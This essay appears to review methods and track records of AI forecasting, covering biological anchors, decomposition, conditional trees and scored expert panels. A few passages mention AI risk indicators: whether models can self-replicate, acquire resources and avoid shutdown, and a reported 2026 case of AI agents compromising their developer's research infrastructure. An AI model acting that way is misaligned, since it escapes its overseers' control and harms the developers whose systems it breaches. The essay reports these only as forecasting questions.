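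The method's history partly supports his claim that it "never works". According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would come in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. But the same paper also lists predictions from around 2000 by Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who both named the late 2020s. Those dates don't look foolish now, so the claim may be too strong.

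Holden Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defended the report as a way to limit the range of plausible dates without identifying one. Training an enormous model by brute force is a wasteful way to get AI, so if it becomes affordable by some date, cleverer methods should produce AI by then or sooner. Epoch AI accordingly calls Cotra's question a "soft upper bound". Karnofsky thereby concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky, because an upper bound gives no reason to think that AI won't come much sooner.

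The choice of anchor affects the forecast date less when effective computation grows faster. The anchors' medians run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a factor of ten trillion. Growing by that factor takes 35 years at about 2.4 times a year, the rate implied by Cotra's inputs for 2025, and less than 13 years at the 10.7 times a year that Alexander reports. This holds only if the rapid growth lasts long enough, and spending can't grow at 2.5 times a year for long.

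Alexander concluded in 2026 that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky described had appeared, and that more computation had produced better AI much as Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky had also argued separately for earlier dates, on the grounds that either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something better before 2050. Quick success for deep learning looks much more likely now than it did in 2020. So Cotra seems to have been right about how progress would happen, while Yudkowsky seems to have been right that her dates were too late.

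Another critic, who writes as Nostalgebraist, correctly argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two numbers. He thought Moore's law was the crucial one, and mentioned the thin evidence for algorithmic progress almost as an afterthought.

### Experiments on splitting an estimate

Psychologists have tested whether decomposition helps with questions whose answers are known. In *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong (not the Stuart Armstrong of the 2014 scheme) studied estimates made by multiplying parts together. When they reanalyzed 15 problems from two earlier studies, they found that decomposition improved accuracy on the nine where the answer was an extreme number that people were very unsure about, but not on the other six. In their own experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems. Decomposition again helped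 with the extreme, uncertain quantities, but it often made the other estimates worse.

Splitting an estimate into parts can reduce error when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 100, while each of three parts that multiply to give the same quantity is typically wrong by a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 7. If all three errors point the same way, it will be wrong by a factor of 27, which is still better than the direct guess. But if the direct guess was only wrong by a factor of 2, splitting it up adds error.

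The computation needed for transformative AI is an extreme and highly uncertain quantity, so this evidence favors Cotra's approach. However, the people in these experiments knew something about the parts they were estimating. Cotra had very little evidence about algorithmic progress, and an error in a yearly rate compounds. If algorithms improve threefold each year but a forecast assumes 1.3-fold, its estimate of the total gain is too low by a factor of 2.3 after one year and about 4,300 after ten.

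A decomposition can also leave something out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with branches for problems such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system and a last branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to the last branch. Others saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. When the branches for the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems were missing instead, the share should have been 61.1% but was 22.7%. Experienced mechanics also largely failed to notice what was missing.

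Cotra's seven branches have gaps of this kind. The last one covers the chance that training would take more computation than any anchor suggests, but no branch covers a new kind of AI that takes much less, or wars and regulation, which could delay a model that developers can already afford. Cotra knew about both omissions. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because of unforeseen obstacles, and too low for late ones, because researchers would have found other routes by then. The car experiments suggest that readers who see only the finished table will give too little weight to what it omits.

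### Multiplying too many steps

The biological anchors model multiplies quantities, so its errors can go in either direction. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps is riskier, because every extra step lowers the answer. Yudkowsky named the resulting mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, which listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% for each stage, Trump's chance was about 2%. He won the nomination, though one result can't prove that 2% was wrong.

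The multiplication is valid only if each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps succeeding, and people find it hard to estimate probabilities this way. Suppose each of six steps has a 90% chance of success in one kind of world and a 10% chance in another, and the two kinds are equally likely. At the outset, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 1.6%. But the chance that all six succeed is half of 0.9⁶, or about 27%. Success at the first few steps is strong evidence of being in the favorable world, so by the last step the chance of success is about 90%. Forecasts of AI often have this structure, because the same growth in computation or investment can make several steps more likely.

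Too much caution about high probabilities also makes a forecast less accurate. If ten steps each have a 99% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 90%. A forecaster who lowers each estimate to 90% because 99% sounds arrogant will get about 35%. If AI could reach the milestone by another route, the product is only a lower bound on the probability of reaching it.

A forecaster can reduce these errors by writing each step as a conditional question ("if the first three happen, how likely is the fourth?"), adding up the other routes, and comparing the result with a direct estimate of the whole. If the two differ widely, the direct estimate isn't necessarily better. People also tend to find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less probable. Multiplying the steps is the standard way to catch that mistake.

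## Near-term questions that bear on a long-term dispute about AI risk

Conditional questions can also help people who disagree about the distant future. If one person thinks AI may well destroy humanity by 2100 and another thinks it almost certainly won't, they can look for an indicator question, one that resolves soon and whose answer should change at least one of their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects to find such questions.

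### Eight weeks of organized disagreement

The first was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 in the institute's 2022 tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

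The participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or yearly world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side to summarize each other's views and look for indicators.

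The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the other group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate accounted for little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The concerned participants knew, for example, that the skeptics thought it would be extremely hard to kill every human. Participants could have summarized an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, though they had plenty of time to learn why.

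Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for indicators. The staff turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four more detailed ones that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 if it did. The researchers then calculated the chance of a catastrophe if it didn't.

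### How much an answer should move a forecast

Suppose Ines thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance. She gives some warning sign a 30% chance of appearing by 2030, and would raise her forecast to 20% if it did. Her two possible future forecasts have to average out to her present one, since otherwise she should change her forecast now. If r is her forecast when the sign doesn't appear, then

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × r = 10%

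so r is about 5.7%. The value of information is the amount by which she expects the answer to improve her log score:

1. At 10%, her expected log score is −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9, or 0.325.
2. If the sign appears, she will be at 20%, where the expected score is 0.500. If it doesn't, she will be at 5.7%, where the expected score is 0.219.
3. The average of these, weighted by 0.3 and 0.7, is 0.303.
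4. The value of information is 0.325 − 0.303, or about 0.022.

With a perfect indicator, she would know for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Her score would then be 0, so the indicator would be worth the full 0.325. The warning sign is worth 6.7% of that. Rosenberg and colleagues mostly compare questions by this percentage, because someone who is already close to 0% has very little uncertainty to remove.

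The measure depends on both how likely an event is and how alarming it would be. If an event has a 1% chance of happening and would raise Ines's forecast to 50%, finding out whether it happens is worth 1.6% as much as perfect information.

A second measure, the value of discrimination, is the amount by which an answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. If their forecasts are a and b, their disagreement is

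(a − b) × [ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(b / (1 − b))]

The measure of disagreement adds up what each person would gain in log score by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. The value of discrimination is the present disagreement minus the expected disagreement once the answer to the near-term question is known. It is negative if the answer is expected to increase their disagreement. The two people may disagree about how likely the indicator is, so the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds.

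Suppose Tom puts the catastrophe at 1% and wouldn't change his mind whether or not the sign appeared. He and Ines are 9 percentage points apart. The gap would grow to 19 points if the sign appeared and shrink to 4.7 if it didn't. If Tom also gives the sign a 30% chance, the expected gap is still 9 points, and their disagreement on the log measure is expected to grow slightly. But if Tom gives the sign only a 5% chance, their combined probability for the sign is 13%. The expected gap then falls to 6.6 points, and the expected disagreement on the log measure falls by 29%.

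So an indicator can usually be expected to narrow the gap between two people only if they disagree about whether it will happen. This makes the dispute about AI harder to narrow, because experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about near-term developments.

### What the search found

The best question for reducing disagreement concerned METR, the group that measures time horizons. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. There were 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, and for 49 of them some version of this question was the most useful one. These are the forecasts of the median pair, under the pseudonyms the study gave them:

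| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Catastrophe, if "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The answer should narrow the gap by about one percentage point, or 5% on the log measure. A "yes" would push them further apart, so all of the expected narrowing comes from the case in which METR finds nothing and Yael worries a little less.

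Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the skeptics, the question was whether the median superforecaster's estimate would reach 5%, and it was worth 1.2% of perfect information to the median skeptic. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates, and it was worth 2.4%. Learning the answer to the concerned group's question would also be expected to increase the median pair's disagreement by 10%, since most skeptics would ignore it. Questions on some popular topics, including faster US economic growth and mandatory testing of AI systems, were worth nothing to the median member of either group.

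The participants didn't always agree on whether an event should raise or lower their forecasts of a catastrophe. The concerned group's most informative question of all had a later deadline. It was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, and eight thought it would make one less likely, because it would suggest that people could control powerful AI.

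### Why the indicators explained so little

Part of the reason is that a skeptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that raises it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already the whole 0.1%.

The two sides also disagree mainly about questions that won't be settled by 2030. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave a 30% chance. But the concerned group's median year for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Most of what could happen before 2030 would give a skeptic who expects the danger to come centuries from now little reason to be alarmed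 about 2100.

The strict definition of a catastrophe accounts for only a little of the gap. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32% and 1%.

People may also be bad at predicting how they would react. The study included two versions of a question about a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI. The median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe, if the disasters happened, at 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version. The same disasters therefore went from a reason to raise the forecast to a reason to lower it. Concerned participants also said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet several lowered them during the project because of the attention AI was getting from policymakers.

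Each group had only 11 people, so much of the ranking of questions could be due to chance. I would therefore treat the 5% figure as a rough estimate for these questions and these people, not as a limit on what any near-term question could do.

*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests another approach, in which each person puts their own probabilities into the structure of the other's reasoning and looks at the result.

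### Conditional trees

The institute's second project looked for better questions by interviewing experts. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe a conditional tree as a diagram of uncertain events in which each branch shows how an answer changes the probability of what comes after it. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, usually in this order:

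1. The interviewee estimates the chance that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100.
2. They name an event that could happen by a date such as 2030, has at least a 10% chance, and would change that estimate a lot.
3. They suppose that it has happened and name a second event for a later date, and then a third.
4. Staff turn the events into questions with resolution criteria.

This produced 75 questions. Superforecasters helped to filter them with one-minute judgements, then rated 13 of them more carefully, along with ten popular questions from public forecasting platforms. These were the top three from the interviews and the top two from the platforms:

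| Question | Origin | Share of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
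| An effort to align superhuman AI succeeds | Platforms | 0.28% |
| AI passes the Turing test in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet | Platforms | 0.27% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.025), but the comparison was biased toward the interview questions. Platform users often pick questions because they are interesting in themselves, and the superforecasters who rated the interview questions had also helped to choose them. Two of the interview questions were random picks from the lower half of the first ranking. Their informativeness averaged 0.14%, about the same as the 0.12% for the platform questions, so filtering the questions may have mattered as much as the interviews.

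One superforecaster's answers also had a large effect. This person gave the second event in the table a 0.5% chance, but said that if it happened, they would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Without this person's answers, the question's average would drop from 3.55% to about 0.5%.

A separate group of concerned experts found questions with later deadlines much more informative. Those questions averaged 5.9% of perfect information, compared with 0.6% for questions resolving by 2030. This fits the adversarial collaboration's finding that 2030 is too early to settle much.

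A full tree also shows how indicators combine. Seven superforecasters forecast the risk of extinction for all 16 combinations of answers to four questions, which avoids multiplying separate updates as if they were independent. Their average forecast was 0.94%. It would be 10.7 times as high if all four warning signs appeared and 0.3 times as high if none did. Since August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has invited the public to forecast four of the most informative indicators and the chance of extinction given each answer.

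### An indicator that has probably resolved

One of the 2023 questions was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or an open Millennium Prize Problem. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. In September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about fluid flow. This appears to meet the condition, but under the rules a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, decides.

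If the panel agrees, the Brier scores will be 0.64 for the median skeptic and 0.81 for the median concerned participant, which would mean the skeptics were slightly better at predicting what AI could do. This hardly affects the main dispute, because the median forecasts of a catastrophe, supposing AI solved such a problem, were 0.12% for the skeptics and 20% for the concerned group, the same as their forecasts at the end of the project.

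Another question, which is harder to judge, was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $10 million after it showed power-seeking behavior, such as hacking on its own initiative. The median forecasts were 5% for the skeptics and 30% for the concerned group. In July 2026, OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents compromised its research infrastructure. This comes close to meeting the condition, but pausing a model's training is probably not an attempt to disable or destroy it.

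### Scoring forecasts that resolve too late

Indicators don't provide a way to score the forecast for 2100 itself. One solution is reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes as challenging top forecasters to predict each other's judgements. For example, Ines's score could depend on how close her forecast is to the median of a second skilled group that she can't talk to. If she believes its members are well informed and trying to be accurate, her best estimate of the truth is also a good guess at their answer.

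In a 2021 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, using questions that did resolve, forecasters rewarded in this way were about as accurate as those rewarded with a proper scoring rule. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method works for questions about 2100, on which skilled groups can disagree by a factor of more than 100.

The main objection is that the method rewards people for guessing what others believe. Suppose Ines has evidence that the other group lacks, so she believes 30% but expects their median to be 10%. If her penalty is the squared gap between her forecast and that median, she expects to lose 0.04 by reporting 30% and nothing by reporting 10%. The score also depends on which group is chosen. In the adversarial collaboration, a forecast of 20% would have scored perfectly against the concerned group's median and badly against the skeptics'.

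Defenders can reply that forecasts for 2100 would otherwise earn no reward for accuracy. Organizers can reduce the problem by having forecasters share their evidence first, and by choosing a reference group with a good record on questions that have resolved. Sharing evidence helps with Ines's problem, but the adversarial collaboration shows that two groups can share their arguments for weeks and still disagree. A good record is of limited use, because most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years. It seems safer to ask people for both their own forecast and their prediction of the group's, as the conditional trees study did with its superforecasters.

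The other option is a later vote. In 2025 the institute gave its expert panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what share of the panel would then choose each as the best match for actual progress. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Critics pointed out that a share of the votes isn't a probability. Suppose Ines sees a 60% chance of progress so fast that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid", and a 40% chance that only 10% will. On average, she expects 58% of the panel to choose "rapid". Tom is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 58% of the panel will choose "rapid". Both would answer 58%, but if asked whether most of the panel would choose "rapid", Ines would say 60% and Tom nearly 100%. By December 2025 the institute had reworded its report to describe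 the 23% as a predicted share of the panel.

One of the survey's authors defended the method because it can reward accuracy on a broad question, and noted that most of the survey's questions resolve in the usual way. Asking for the probability of a majority would keep that advantage and allow an ordinary Brier score. There is no direct evidence yet on how well the vote will work, because it won't take place until the end of 2030. The graders of Kurzweil's predictions often disagreed even after the date had passed, so the panel may be divided too. But its members will have seen what happened, while the reference group in reciprocal scoring has to answer beforehand.

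## Forecasting panels scored on AI progress, 2022 to 2026

People who forecast events as far ahead as 2100 often answer questions about the next few years too, and some of those questions have now resolved. The largest early set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and they tried both to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.

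Four of those questions were about AI's performance on tests. Both groups had thought every one of the results unlikely:

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
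| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The average was 9.7% for the superforecasters and 24.6% for the experts. All four results came from the same improvements in language models, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

### The Olympiad under two scoring rules

The Olympiad forecasts show how much the choice of scoring rule can matter:

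| Group | Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 |

By the Brier score, both groups did almost as badly as possible, and only 0.12 separates them. By the log score, the gap is 1.32, which is more than the entire penalty for giving 30% to something that happens. If two forecasters give probabilities a and b to an event that happens, and b is the higher, then

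Brier gap = (b − a)(2 − a − b)

Log gap = ln(b / a)

The Brier gap depends mainly on the difference between the two probabilities, 2.3% and 8.6%, which is only 6.3 percentage points, while the log gap depends on their ratio, which is 3.7. If the forecasts had been 52.3% and 58.6%, also 6.3 points apart, the Brier gap would have fallen by about half and the log gap by more than 90%, to 0.11.

One gold medal can't prove that 2.3% was an unreasonable forecast in 2022. But under either scoring rule, the superforecasters' forecast had the better expected score only if the true chance was below about 5%.

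### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like falling from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

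The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but not overall, partly because they made larger errors on other topics. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, and the corresponding forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on the first and less accurate on the second, so it isn't clear that they understood technology better in general.

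Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The "no change" rule does well on such questions but would have failed on the AI benchmarks. Someone who cares mainly about AI should therefore compare forecasters with these rules on the AI questions alone.

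### Why a group does better than its members

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians did not beat trend extrapolation. They probably beat a forecast of no change, though the evidence for that is weak.

For a group's mean forecast, some improvement is guaranteed whenever the members disagree:

average Brier score of the members = Brier score of their mean forecast + variance of their forecasts

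Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 10%, 30% and 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.447. The mean forecast, 40%, scores 0.36. The difference of 0.087 is the variance of the three forecasts. The mean forecast can score worse than the best forecaster, as it does here, but it can't score worse than the average of the individual scores.

The median has no such guarantee. In this example it is 30%, which scores 0.49, slightly worse than the members' average score. But one extreme answer hardly moves the median, which is useful when some participants are careless or misread the question.

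Neither method removes an error that everyone shares. If every member of a group puts the probability of an Olympiad gold medal between 1% and 10%, the median will also be in that range. Adding weak forecasters can also make a group's forecasts worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters on the website Metaculus. For each question, the probability a team gave to the actual outcome was divided by the probability the professionals gave it. The team's score was 100 times the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the questions. A team of the ten best programs scored −0.26, almost level with the professionals. A team of all 274 programs scored −12.08, so it typically gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did.

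### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament's organizers hoped that near-term results would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. But the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

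This is a weak test because the participants were similar in accuracy, and 38 questions on several subjects give a noisy measure of each person's skill. It could easily have missed a real but modest link. The result does count against the claim that the tournament has already proved either the worried or the unworried right.

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The participants who were best at this gave lower estimates of every extinction risk, so the method would have favored the less worried participants. Participants who predicted real events more accurately did not tend to give lower estimates.

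The long-run figures have other problems. One reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction. Another noted that the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. Nobody knows how large this effect would be for the experts. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

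### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked its readers to make forecasts for 2025, and Epoch AI analyzed the 421 responses. The respondents were far from typical. Most had found the survey through social media or the site's newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

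The survey asked for the best AI score by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks that are relevant to AI research:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Share of the actual rise that the forecast expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
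| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

These forecasts were good, and almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but the overall verdict depends on details. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known result was 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the error. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was off by 7.1 points, only a little better than the 9.2-point error from predicting no change.

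The starting scores also changed while the survey was open. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7%. Some forecasters reasoned from the old SWE-bench score. Others made avoidable mistakes. A few forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest score possible. On Cybench, many thought that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous.

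Forecasts about the wider world were less accurate. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for AI in four areas. OpenAI raised three of them, for which the median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%. The average Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. The 30% forecast was for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where many respondents doubted that AI could give real help to non-experts. The fourth question, on AI's powers of persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. Question writers can avoid this problem by not relying on one company's internal labels.

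The largest error was in forecasting the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024, but revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. By this calculation, the outdated starting figure explains about half of the error, measured as a ratio, and unexpectedly fast growth explains the rest. Epoch AI attributes more of the error to growth, because many of the written explanations assumed that revenue would only double or triple in a year.

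By contrast, forecasters overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The result was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate. This is plausible for public opinion, but revenue had a clear trend and their forecasts of it were still far off.

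As in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy was little guide to whose long-run views were right. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

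### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey each recorded opinions at one time. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a fixed panel new questions every month, so researchers can also track how panelists' views change. The panel's 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, and participants explain their reasoning in writing.

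For most quantities, each person gives a median, a low value and a high value. They think the result has a 25% chance of falling below the low value and a 25% chance of exceeding the high value. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, with a low value of 9%. This format makes calibration easy to check, because about half of all results should fall between a well-calibrated person's low and high values.

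It also shows how much of the uncertainty is within each expert's forecast and how much is between experts. Suppose one expert expects 10% and another expects 20%, and each gives their own estimate a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance within each forecast is 25, and the variance between their central estimates is also 25, so someone who adopts one expert's range will see only half of the total variance. The real panel was close to this, with 49% of the variation within experts and 51% between them. Differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small, so the disagreement isn't mainly between professions.

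In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first survey about how important AI will be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with 7 for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 for a technology of the century, such as electricity. The superforecasters who answered both times raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's barely changed. The gap between superforecasters and experts shrank by just over half in nine months.

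The same survey asked about AGI, defined as an affordable AI system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The widely quoted median year, 2050, assumes that this happens. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance of AGI before 2065. If the remaining 20% counts as "not before 2100", the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the chance under that assumption reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%), which is around 2057.

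The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, this time measured as the length of task that AI completes with 80% success. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's original trend. A doubling time of four months would have given about 6.4 hours.

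Their longer-term forecast was even more cautious. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. Extending the seven-month trend from a forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 gives eight hours by about September 2027. Experts could defend 2030 by expecting a slowdown, but it doesn't follow from the trend they seem to have used for 2026.

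### Todd's comparison

Most of the panel's questions aren't due for years, but events have already overtaken some of the forecasts. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, included several of them in his October 2026 comparison of forecasters:

| Question | Forecasts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Median expert: 75% by 2030. Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
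| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the other groups | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most: about 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | Just over 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Work tasks assisted by AI | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

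Murphy and colleagues found that only 23% of the experts expected AI to reach 90% on FrontierMath by 2030, and AI reached that score more than three years early.

Todd gives two reasons for his own low forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also thought about benchmark gains in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

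Scores can't keep doubling near the top of a benchmark, so a forecaster can do better by extrapolating the odds, meaning the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 50% to 67%. For FrontierMath, the result depends heavily on the starting point. The odds rose 2.2-fold from o3's 24% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later, and continuing at that pace gives 55% by September 2026. They rose 34-fold from the earlier score of 2%, which gives 91%, close to the actual 94%. The two starting scores are only weeks apart, and a forecaster would have needed a good reason to prefer the lower one.

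### Whether Todd chose a fair set of questions

Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI depends on which forecasts he compared, and when. By October 2026, AI could already have passed the level forecast for December, but a forecast that was too high couldn't be proved wrong until December. Questions that resolve early because AI passed the forecast level will therefore make forecasters look too cautious. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, but it didn't count as a miss. But this timing problem can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath, and it doesn't affect the forecasts for the end of 2025.

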